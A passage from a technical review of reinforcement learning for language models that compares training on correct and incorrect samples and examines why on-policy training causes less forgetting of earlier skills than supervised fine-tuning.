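Training on only the correct samples maximises the probability of a right answer, and training on only the incorrect samples minimises the probability of a wrong one. Because these probabilities sum to one, the two methods would train identical policies with exact gradients, which is the baseline identity again. The difference must come from training on a few samples at a time.

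Zhu and colleagues explain it token by token. If a wrong answer contains a token t with probability π(t), the negative update changes the logits in proportion to

token t: −π(t) × (1 − π(t))

any other token v: +π(t) × π(v)

This is the softmax step from earlier, multiplied by how often the policy samples t. The probability of a token at 99% hardly changes, so ordinary grammar survives even when it appears in wrong answers. The policy shifts toward what was already the next most likely option. Once it no longer produces wrong answers to a problem, the updates for that problem stop.

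A positive update does the opposite of a negative one, so it lowers the logit of every token the policy didn't sample, including tokens that lead to other right answers. Suppose A and B are both right and the policy gives each 50%. If it samples A, one positive step with a learning rate of 1 raises A to 73%, and the next sample will probably be A too. Although the expected change in the logits is zero, chance gains like this one compound until one answer is left. Negative-only training would keep both at 50%, because it updates only on wrong answers. In the actual runs, entropy (how spread out the next-token predictions are) stayed close to the original model's under negative-only training and dropped quickly under positive-only training.

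This result fits poorly with the mode-seeking account, in which negative gradients concentrate a policy and imitation spreads it. Here, imitating the policy's own samples concentrated it. Online best-of-N, which Tajwar and colleagues also count as mode-seeking, works the same way. The incorrect samples also came from the current policy, so they consisted mostly of likely tokens, and lowering the probability of a likely token flattens the distribution.

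Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) tested that last step in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. Within wrong answers, penalizing the most likely tokens more strongly raised entropy, while penalizing the least likely tokens more strongly lowered it, as the softmax formula predicts.

Zhu and colleagues found that performance declined noticeably after hundreds of steps of training on only incorrect answers. To address this, they proposed Weighted-REINFORCE, which adds the correct answers back at a tenth of the weight. It didn't decline in this way, matched PPO's 76.6% pass@1 on MATH, and had the best AIME score at k = 256 (56.7%). Tang, Zhan and colleagues also found that correct answers should count for less than incorrect ones, but they got their best results with correct answers at half the weight.

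### Other models and harder tasks

*Mirage or Method?* (2025) repeated the comparison with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using DAPO, a variant of GRPO, as the method that trains on both correct and incorrect samples. SynLogic is a set of logic puzzles that both models almost always fail before training.

| Training | Qwen, MATH500 | Llama, MATH500 | Qwen, SynLogic | Llama, SynLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
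| None | 40.8 | 32.5 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Right answers only | 70.3 | 35.7 | 24.8 | 13.0 |
| Wrong answers only | 68.7 | 36.9 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Both | 71.0 | 38.6 | 42.6 | 21.0 |

On mathematics, training on only the correct or only the incorrect samples worked nearly as well as training on both. On the puzzles, the models learned nothing from incorrect samples alone, probably because their next choice after a wrong answer was usually also wrong. Entropy stayed high on the puzzles too, so varied answers help only if some of them are correct.

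In the same paper, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-7B from 40.8% to 57.5% on MATH500, and rewarding incorrect answers raised it to 57.0%. Both lowered Llama's score. Some of Qwen's mathematics gain in any of these experiments therefore has little to do with which answers training rewards. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) cites evidence that training with verifiable rewards works less well on Llama models than on Qwen.

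Results conflict for models that had already learned to imitate the long reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, further trained the 7-billion-parameter version of these models. It scored 55.3% on AIME 2024 before this training, 54.9% after training on only wrong answers and 49.2% after training on only right ones. Its average on four tests outside the training domain rose from 59.8% to 64.7% with only wrong answers and to 61.3% with only right ones. Training on both kinds also gave 64.7%. Tang, Zhan and colleagues used the same model and found that training on either kind alone damaged it.

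The treatment of problems for which every sampled answer was wrong may explain this. Mu and colleagues computed GRPO's coefficients before discarding samples, so those problems had no effect. Tang, Zhan and colleagues followed the earlier recipe, in which every wrong answer counts. They also applied it to Qwen3-8B-Base. With negative-only training, that model made no steady progress and eventually produced garbled text. With positive-only training, it at first learned to guess answers without working them out.

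### RAFT against GRPO

In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) reached a conclusion that seems to contradict Zhu and colleagues'. They compared GRPO with RAFT, which trains only on correct answers, and with RAFT++, which adds importance weights and clipping to RAFT. They sampled four answers to each problem from the policy. Scores are average accuracy on three mathematics tests, over 16 answers per problem.

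| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE (+1 and −1) | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

GRPO beat RAFT++ by less than a point on both models. REINFORCE used the same importance weights and clipping as RAFT++ but also trained on the wrong answers at full weight, and it scored 2.2 and 3.4 points lower than RAFT++.

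Xiong and colleagues changed one part at a time with the Llama model to find out why GRPO outperforms REINFORCE. Dropping problems whose sampled answers were all wrong gave the largest improvement. Dropping problems whose sampled answers were all right hardly helped, and dividing by the standard deviation added little. They conclude that GRPO does better mainly because it ignores problems with only wrong answers. A simplified method that drops both kinds of problem and otherwise keeps plain REINFORCE scored 56.4 and 28.5, about the same as GRPO.

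Subtracting each group's average reward also gives zero weight to problems whose sampled answers are all wrong, so it should have helped in the same way, but it didn't improve the reward. The ablation, which covers one small model, is good evidence that such problems hurt plain REINFORCE, but weaker evidence about why GRPO works.

RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about 100 iterations, then slowed down as its entropy fell. Raising the clipping limit on increases in token probability from 20% to 28% per round kept entropy higher, and the Llama model then did better late in training. So a higher clipping limit can provide part of what negative samples contribute in GRPO.

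### How the two results fit together

The two papers differ mostly in emphasis. Xiong and colleagues measured average accuracy, which is pass@1. At k = 1, Zhu and colleagues' positive-only model was also within about two points of GRPO on all three tests. The large differences appear at high k, which the RAFT experiments didn't measure. Both papers found that positive-only training makes entropy collapse, so RAFT++ would probably have fallen behind at high k too.

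Hopeless problems, for which every sampled answer is wrong, hurt Llama-3.2-3B but not the model that Zhu and colleagues trained, even though they kept such problems in. These problems may have been rare for their model, which started at 63% accuracy on MATH. If it had a 63% chance of solving every problem, only about 0.03% of groups of eight answers would contain no correct one. Llama-3.2-3B started at 13% on its tests, and at that rate 57% of groups of four would contain none. These figures are rough because real problems vary in difficulty, but the gap is large. When most groups contain no correct answer, most of the negative updates move probability from one mistake to another.

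On this reading, training on wrong answers helps when right answers are already among the policy's likely alternatives; otherwise, the policy needs right answers to train on. The puzzle results support this, and they also show that the benefit of a negative gradient depends on the starting model even when every sample comes from the current policy.

### Wrong answers that contain right steps

As in Ren's prime-counting example, a wrong answer to a long problem is often mostly right. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured how penalizing such answers affects the right ones. For each question, they started from the same model, made a single GRPO update, and recorded how the probability of the sampled right answers changed. On some questions it barely rose, and on others it fell, a form of likelihood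 displacement. Without the negative coefficients, it rose several times as much on many of these questions. The wrong answers to these questions were typically nearly correct, or correct but in the wrong format.

Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did slightly worse when trained for a whole run without the negative coefficients, averaging 39.8 over five tests, compared with 41.1 for GRPO. Making the sampled correct answers more likely evidently doesn't guarantee that the model will solve more problems.

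The remedy is to penalize tokens less when they resemble those of right answers, as Ren describes. The method measures resemblance by the model's hidden state and prediction error at each token, and sets the threshold by how strongly the right answers support one another. The average score rose to 41.9 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and from 33.9 to 36.3 for Qwen2.5-3B. These gains are fragile, because most of the smaller model's improvement over GRPO comes from solving one extra AIME problem. The larger model's improvement comes from the two shortest tests, and its scores on MATH500 and OlympiadBench fell.

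*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the analysis to models that call a search engine. In its theory, the harm grows when incorrect responses resemble correct ones and when the incorrect responses have low probability under the policy.

Another remedy is to mark the good steps in wrong answers. In *Unearthing Gems from Stones*, Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025) split wrong answers into steps and had a language model and a step-scoring model judge each one. Where both rated a step as good, training penalized it less or even rewarded it. The method uses a fixed dataset, so it doesn't test on-policy training, but a preliminary experiment shows how much a model can learn from wrong answers. Qwen2.5-14B scored 41.7% on AIME 2024 after fine-tuning to imitate 19,000 long solutions with wrong final answers. Fine-tuning on correct solutions to the same problems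 gave 52.8%, and the standard instruction-tuned version scored 10.0%. In *Learning from Mistakes* (2026), imitating wrong solutions gave higher pass@k on unfamiliar tasks than imitating correct ones.

Discarding near-misses altogether would be a mistake. Di and colleagues cite evidence that a model learns more from them than from random wrong answers. Near-misses are informative because they resemble correct answers, but this resemblance also makes it risky to lower the probability of the whole answer.

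### Endpoint probing

The experiments so far remove one sign and look at the result. Wang and colleagues left training intact and, as in their NPO experiment, worked back from the final model. They call its responses to a set of held-out prompts endpoints, and at each saved checkpoint they compute

score = (gradient of the loss on the endpoints) · (gradient of the training loss)

A positive score means that a small training step would make the final responses more likely. Because gradients add, the score is the exact sum of contributions from the positive and negative terms. In a check against real single steps, the score predicted the change in the endpoint loss almost perfectly. The score doesn't measure quality, since the final responses may not be good.

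They applied this to DPO on UltraFeedback with Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B. With Pythia and held-out prompts from the same dataset, the positive term accounted for most of the effect, and the negative term had no clear effect on the endpoints. With prompts from a different dataset of requests for help, the positive term moved both models towards their final responses early in training, while the negative term moved them away. Later, the negative term moved them closer and the positive term held them back. For Qwen, this reversal came between steps 120 and 150.

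Wang and colleagues tested whether the positive and negative terms are still useful when they oppose the endpoints, by removing each term during the phase of training when it did. Win rates fell when they removed the negative term early in training, and also when they removed the positive term later. They conclude that the opposing term acts as a useful restraint. However, they didn't rescale the remaining term, so each ablation also changed the size of the updates.

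PPO and GRPO showed no swap. The positive updates always pointed towards the final responses and the negative updates always pointed away, and the two nearly cancelled out. This held for PPO with a learned reward model and for GRPO on function calling, customer service and mathematics. Wang and colleagues suggest that the negative updates sustain exploration, which fits the entropy results above. But the opposition is puzzling, because with right-or-wrong rewards and fully on-policy samples, the positive and negative updates should on average push in the same direction. Something in real training prevents this, perhaps the low sampling temperature used in several of the runs, which over-represents the policy's most likely responses.

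DPO was also run on-policy to test whether fresh data explained the contrast with offline DPO. Before each of 240 updates, Qwen3-1.7B wrote two responses to each of 128 prompts, and a reward model ranked them. The final model beat its fine-tuned starting point in 62.1% of comparisons. The positive and negative terms swapped roles at about the same point as in offline DPO, so on-policy sampling alone doesn't determine what the negative term does. However, this was a single run, and the probe used one fixed set of 500 pairs drawn from the whole run, so most of them weren't fresh at the checkpoint being probed.

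### Scheduling the negative term

The swap suggested a schedule for DPO that starts with the positive term alone and shifts gradually to the negative term alone, doubling whichever term remains. With Qwen3-1.7B, plain DPO beat the fine-tuned starting model in 72.1% of comparisons, and various schedules beat it in 83.6% to 87.9%. With Llama-3-8B, plain DPO won 67.1% and the schedules won 69.5% to 77.5%. GPT-5.5 judged the answers without correcting for length, so longer answers could account for part of the gain.

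These schedules remove the negative term early and the positive term late, both of which were harmful in the ablations. The doubling may explain why the results differ, in which case the harm in the ablations came mostly from smaller updates.

The gains for PPO and GRPO are harder to interpret. For these methods, the schedules weaken or strengthen only the negative term, and Wang and colleagues chose the settings on validation data. For function calling, the schedule they chose never weakened the negative term by more than 0.1%. Such a small change seems unlikely to improve a model, so that gain may come from selection or chance.

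### From checked answers to human preferences

A mathematics answer is right or wrong regardless of what else the policy writes, but a learned reward has no fixed zero separating good responses from bad ones. Zhu and colleagues point out that after normalisation, the sign of a response's reward depends on the rest of its batch. Training on only the incorrect samples then means training on responses that score below the current average, which may include good ones once the policy has improved.

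The filter that mattered in the RAFT experiments also has no direct equivalent when a reward model scores the responses. Mu and colleagues note that reward models rarely give two responses exactly the same score, so a group of uniformly poor responses still produces updates. Under GRPO, these updates can be as large as any others. Rewards of 3.99, 4.00 and 4.01 become advantages of −1.22, 0 and +1.22, just as rewards of 1, 5 and 9 would. If the small differences are errors in the reward model, training makes some responses less likely for no good reason.

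Pass@k is also less useful without a program that can check answers. A user who asks for advice has no such program to pick the right one out of 256 attempts, although a reward model can choose among several candidates. Variety may still be valuable in itself, but these experiments didn't measure it in open-ended conversation.

The softmax calculations don't depend on where the reward comes from, so lowering the probability of likely tokens should flatten a chat model's predictions too. Shared content should be at least as much of a problem, since two replies to the same request often share most of their substance. There is less evidence on preferences. Of these studies, only the one by Wang and colleagues used learned preference rewards, and it removed a term completely only in DPO on a fixed dataset. None of the studies trained a chat model solely on its own fresh, below-average responses.

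## Which factor protects earlier skills

Training a model on a new task can damage abilities it already had, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Online reinforcement learning tends to cause less of it than supervised fine-tuning. The two methods differ in where the responses come from and in whether training lowers the probability of some of them, so either difference could explain why the model keeps more of its earlier skills.

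### Four objectives on one task

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with either GRPO or supervised fine-tuning. GRPO gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no KL penalty. Stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, wrote the supervised answers for mathematics and science. *RL's Razor* measures forgetting as the drop in scores on six unrelated tests of knowledge, coding, instruction following and similar skills.

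A model that learns more of a new task usually loses more of its earlier skills, so Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs that GRPO and supervised fine-tuning could reach. As accuracy on the new task rose, scores on the old tasks stayed nearly flat with GRPO but fell with supervised fine-tuning, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

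On the science questions, they added two more methods to separate the two differences:

| | Offline | On-policy |
|---|---|---|
| Positive-only | Supervised fine-tuning: forgot more | REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0: forgot little |
| With a negative gradient | SimPO: forgot more | GRPO: forgot little |

This form of REINFORCE samples answers from the current policy and imitates the correct ones. SimPO used the supervised answers as its preferred responses and wrong answers from an external model as its rejected ones. REINFORCE behaved much like GRPO, and SimPO behaved much like supervised fine-tuning. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore conclude that on-policy data, rather than the negative gradient, protects old skills.

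The baseline identity predicts the on-policy half of this result. For each prompt, the two methods have the same expected direction of update, and GRPO drew 64 answers per prompt, enough to keep its updates close to that average. The match shows that a policy can retain its skills without negative coefficients, but negative coefficients might still help when there are fewer samples.

The offline half is weaker evidence. SimPO has no reference policy to hold it near its starting point, and wrong answers from another model are likely to contain tokens to which the policy already assigns low probability, which is when squeezing is strongest. DPO on the model's own wrong answers might have caused less forgetting, since DPO on self-generated pairs preserved earlier abilities in the CroCo experiment. The four-way comparison also covers only one task and one small model.

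### More positive-only training

*Retaining by Doing* offers a second test. Chen and colleagues trained models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on one of three tasks (instruction following, general knowledge (MMLU) or Countdown puzzles), then tested them on the other two, as well as on mathematics and safety. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the answers used for supervised training. The table gives the change on the new task first, then the average change on the others, in percentage points.

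| Model and new task | Supervised fine-tuning | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, instructions | +25.2 / −27.8 | +17.8 / −7.7 | +18.4 / −3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, knowledge | +11.1 / −38.5 | +8.6 / +0.1 | +14.6 / +0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | +25.5 / −36.4 | +7.5 / +0.8 | +60.4 / +0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instructions | +24.2 / −5.6 | +5.7 / −2.9 | +17.0 / −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, knowledge | +9.4 / −14.6 | +6.4 / +0.6 | +8.4 / −0.2 |
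| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | +10.4 / −29.2 | +11.9 / +0.1 | +29.2 / +0.3 |

REINFORCE is again positive-only here, apart from any KL penalty. On Countdown with Qwen, it learned slightly more than supervised fine-tuning and forgot nothing, while supervised fine-tuning lost 29 points on other tasks. Some other results are less informative because REINFORCE learned little. On instruction following, GRPO learned more than REINFORCE and forgot less, so GRPO's coefficients may give some extra protection there.

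Chen and colleagues also removed GRPO's KL penalty. The trade-off between learning and forgetting hardly changed, except for the Llama models on instruction following.

They then varied how fresh the data were. Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers generated by the starting model caused a lot of forgetting. When the model generated a new set of answers at the start of each pass, it reached similar or better accuracy with little or no forgetting. This procedure resembles RAFT and has no negative gradient, so the difference must come from the samples.

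### Distance from the starting model

Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting regardless of the training method. They needed hundreds of runs, so they built a toy task from images of handwritten digits. Any even label counts as correct for an even digit, and any odd label for an odd digit, so many different policies are perfectly accurate. They first trained a small network on both this task and classifying pictures of clothing. They then trained it on the digits alone and measured forgetting as the drop in its accuracy on clothing.

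When plotted against KL(π_ref || π), averaged over the new task's inputs, forgetting followed the same curve for reinforcement learning and for two arbitrary supervised labellings (R² = 0.96). Measures of how far the network's weights had moved reached an R² of at most 0.58. In the language models, R² was 0.71.

If this distance determines forgetting, supervised fine-tuning should cause little of it when the labels keep the policy close to where it started. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this with labels from an "oracle", the distribution closest to the starting network's among those containing only correct answers. Training on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Labels from a network already trained with reinforcement learning gave about the same trade-off as reinforcement learning. So in the toy task, a policy could keep its old skill without fresh samples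 or a negative gradient.

The oracle result doesn't carry over easily to language models. Keeping only the starting model's correct answers amounts to sampling from the same kind of oracle, yet Chen and colleagues found that training on them caused severe forgetting. The likely reason is that the dataset had at most five answers per prompt, and repeated training on so few makes those answers more likely instead of reproducing the distribution they came from. After instruction training, Llama-3.2-1B had a KL of 52.4 from its starting point with this method and 2.6 with GRPO.

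KL is also a less reliable predictor of forgetting outside the toy task. Across the models, methods and tasks that Chen and colleagues measured, the correlation between the two was 0.52. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO on Countdown produced a KL of 34.9 and a drop of 0.9 points, while supervised fine-tuning on the model's own answers to knowledge questions produced a KL of 3.0 and a drop of 14 points. This may be partly because KL values from different tasks aren't on the same scale. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, but it had only six runs for each combination of model and task.

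### The KL-minimal theorem

Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, with rewards of 0 and 1, policy gradient training converges to the always-correct policy with the smallest KL(π || π_ref). This gives a reason to expect on-policy training to stay close to the reference policy.

Take the earlier example in which the starting policy gives good responses A and B probabilities of 30% and 5%, and bad response C 65%. The closest policy that avoids C keeps A and B in their original ratio:

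| Final policy | KL(π \|\| π_ref) |
|---|---|
| 86% A, 14% B | 1.05 |
| Always A | 1.20 |
| Always B | 3.00 |

All three are perfectly accurate. A supervised dataset written by someone who prefers B would lead to the last one.

The proof treats training as a repeated cycle. The policy generates responses, the reward removes the wrong ones, and the policy fits what remains. Removing the wrong responses gives the closest always-correct distribution to the current policy, and fitting then looks for the nearest policy the model can represent. The theorem assumes:

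- a finite set of responses;
- a set of possible policies that forms an exponential family, in which every response has some probability;
- at least one policy in that family that is always correct;
- a fit that is exact in every cycle, or errors that add up to a finite total.

The second and third assumptions conflict whenever a wrong response exists, because a policy that gives every response a nonzero probability can't always be correct. So the theorem can only describe a limit that the policy approaches. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks don't generally form an exponential family.

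Ordinary policy gradient training doesn't satisfy the last assumption, because it takes a small step and samples again without completing the fit. If each response has its own logit, A's lead over B grows throughout training, from 6 to 1 at the start to about 70 to 1 by the time C has fallen to 1%, so the result isn't the KL-minimal policy. But a policy that always chose A would still be much closer to the starting point than one that always chose B. The explanation therefore still holds roughly, in that on-policy training builds on correct answers the model already gives, while supervised data may require different ones.

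### The reward-variance account

In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) credit the advantage of reinforcement learning to the variance of the rewards. But Shenfeld and colleagues write that the paper credits negative examples, and that their own four-way comparison contradicts this claim.

They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct on seven image-question tasks in succession. By the end, accuracy on each task had fallen from its peak by an average of 10.4 points with supervised fine-tuning and 2.3 with GRPO. The original model scored 47.5 on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test. It scored 30.6 after supervised fine-tuning and 48.3 after GRPO. Removing GRPO's KL penalty barely changed the average over the seven tasks, though the later runs became unstable and needed restarts.

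Their theorem defines the forgetting risk of an update as its squared size, with more weight on directions to which the old tasks are sensitive. Apart from an error term, it states that

expected risk of a reinforcement learning update = variance of the reward × risk of a supervised update

For rewards between 0 and 1, the variance is at most a quarter. Halving the length of a supervised step would also cut the risk of forgetting to a quarter, but the shorter step would teach less of the new task. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why reinforcement learning forgets less at equal accuracy on the new task.

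This explanation also fits GRPO poorly. The derivation uses the reward minus a baseline, but GRPO also divides that difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The division makes the average squared coefficient 1 in every group with mixed rewards, which cancels the variance factor, yet GRPO was among the methods with the least forgetting.

Subtracting the average reward makes the coefficients of wrong answers negative, which links it indirectly to negative examples. It also cuts the mean squared coefficient from 0.90 to 0.09 if a policy answers correctly 90% of the time. But Lai and colleagues did not run reinforcement learning with only positive examples, so they could not test whether the negative coefficients mattered. Their supervised runs also used a learning rate ten times as high, which could account for some of the forgetting.

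### Why mode-seeking can preserve old skills

If reinforcement learning is mode-seeking, it would seem likely to forget more than a mode-covering method. Chen and colleagues tested this in the bell-curve experiment mentioned earlier. The target had an old hump representing prior knowledge and a new hump representing the new task. They trained each policy until its overlap with the new hump had risen by 0.9.

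When the policy was a single curve, its overlap with the old hump fell by 0.70 under reverse KL and 0.64 under forward KL. When it had two curves, one already on the old hump, forward KL caused more forgetting. It stretched the other curve towards the new hump and took probability from the old one, whose overlap fell by 0.12. Reverse KL moved the other curve to the new hump and left the probability on the old one almost unchanged. Chen and colleagues argue that a language model resembles the two-curve policy because it already has many kinds of behaviour. However, reverse KL began to cause forgetting when they moved the new hump further away.

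Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, worked out the two-curve case mathematically. Let β be the share of the policy's probability on the old mode. If the modes don't overlap and the training data contain only the new task, the forward KL is

−log(1 − β) + mismatch within the new mode

The first term is 1.39 when β is 75%, and it falls to zero only when β does. Supervised fine-tuning therefore removes the old mode completely if it runs long enough, even when the policy already models that mode perfectly.

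When the target gives the old mode a share α, reverse KL has its minimum at β = α. It also hardly moves the old curve, because only samples that could belong to either mode contribute to that movement. The bound on the share of such samples is proportional to e^(−δ²/8), where δ is the distance between the modes in standard deviations. At δ = 6, this factor is about 1%.

Here, however, the reverse KL target includes the old mode, while the supervised data used for forward KL don't. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan show that if a fifth of the supervised data came from the old mode, forward KL would keep exactly a fifth of the probability there. Whether the old mode survives therefore depends more on what the target contains than on the direction of the divergence. A KL penalty towards the starting policy can put the old mode into the target of reinforcement learning, but Shenfeld and colleagues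 and Chen and colleagues both found little forgetting without a penalty.

The two-curve model also leaves out how a network shares parameters between prompts. In the language model experiments, the old skills involve prompts that neither method uses in training, so whether the network keeps those skills depends on this sharing.

### Small batches and changing data

A policy that samples its own data can lose the old mode by chance, even when the target includes it. If the policy gives the old mode probability β, a batch of N samples misses it with probability (1 − β)^N. For a batch of 32, that is 19% when β is 5% and 72% when β is 1%. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan call this old-mode starvation. A batch with no old samples produces an update based only on the new task, which can make the old mode rarer still.

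Their remedy replaces a fraction λ of each batch with stored samples from the old mode and corrects for the change with importance weights. These weights never exceed 1 / (1 − λ), so they avoid the erratic values that importance weighting usually produces. With λ at 10% and β at 1%, the chance that a batch contains no samples from the old mode falls from 72% to 2.5%.

*Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) found a related problem in language models. As a policy changes, so do the answers it generates and learns from, and this shift can itself cause forgetting. To isolate the effect, the study used supervised fine-tuning on the successful answers from a training run. Shuffling these answers caused less forgetting than keeping their original order, and so did mixing earlier successes back in. So although on-policy sampling can protect what a model knew before training, it can also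 put skills learned during training at risk.

### When on-policy data is not enough

Results from self-distillation conflict on whether fresh samples are enough to protect earlier skills. In self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), the model writes an answer, and a teacher supplies a target for every token. The teacher is a copy of the model that is given extra information, such as feedback on that answer. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that SDPO balanced learning and forgetting better than GRPO on a programming task, and that supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's answers caused more forgetting. But Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, trained models on several tasks in succession and found that SDPO caused more forgetting than GRPO and sometimes collapsed. They trace the failures to a loop in which the teacher and the student amplify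 each other's errors. Both SDPO and GRPO use fresh samples, so the training signal must matter as well.

Offline training can also cause little forgetting if it leaves out certain tokens. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared supervised data with a model's own samples and found many "confident conflicts" in the supervised data, which are tokens the model considered very unlikely while being confident about another choice. Leaving those tokens out of the loss nearly eliminated forgetting, without new samples or a negative gradient. This suggests that sampling from the policy helps because the policy's own answers seldom contain such tokens. When supervised data contains them, the gradient that raises their logits is close to its maximum.

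The choice of teacher matters for a similar reason. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), training on answers from Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in Gemma-3-12B than in Qwen3-14B. The supervised Qwen model also beat the reinforcement learning models on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* describes training Qwen3-8B on company documents mixed with general chat. The model kept its chat skills better when it had written the chat answers itself than when Qwen3-32B had written them.

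Some of the measured forgetting may be a change of style. A LessWrong post, *why does off model sft degrade capabilities*, argues that a model trained on another model's answers stops laying out its reasoning the way it had learned to, and that training on its own answers restores the lost performance. But Shenfeld and colleagues found a deeper change when they compared how each trained model and the starting model represented random Wikipedia paragraphs. On a scale where 1 means no change, the score was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning, although both models had learned the new task equally well. The comparison doesn't show how much of the change a little more training could undo.
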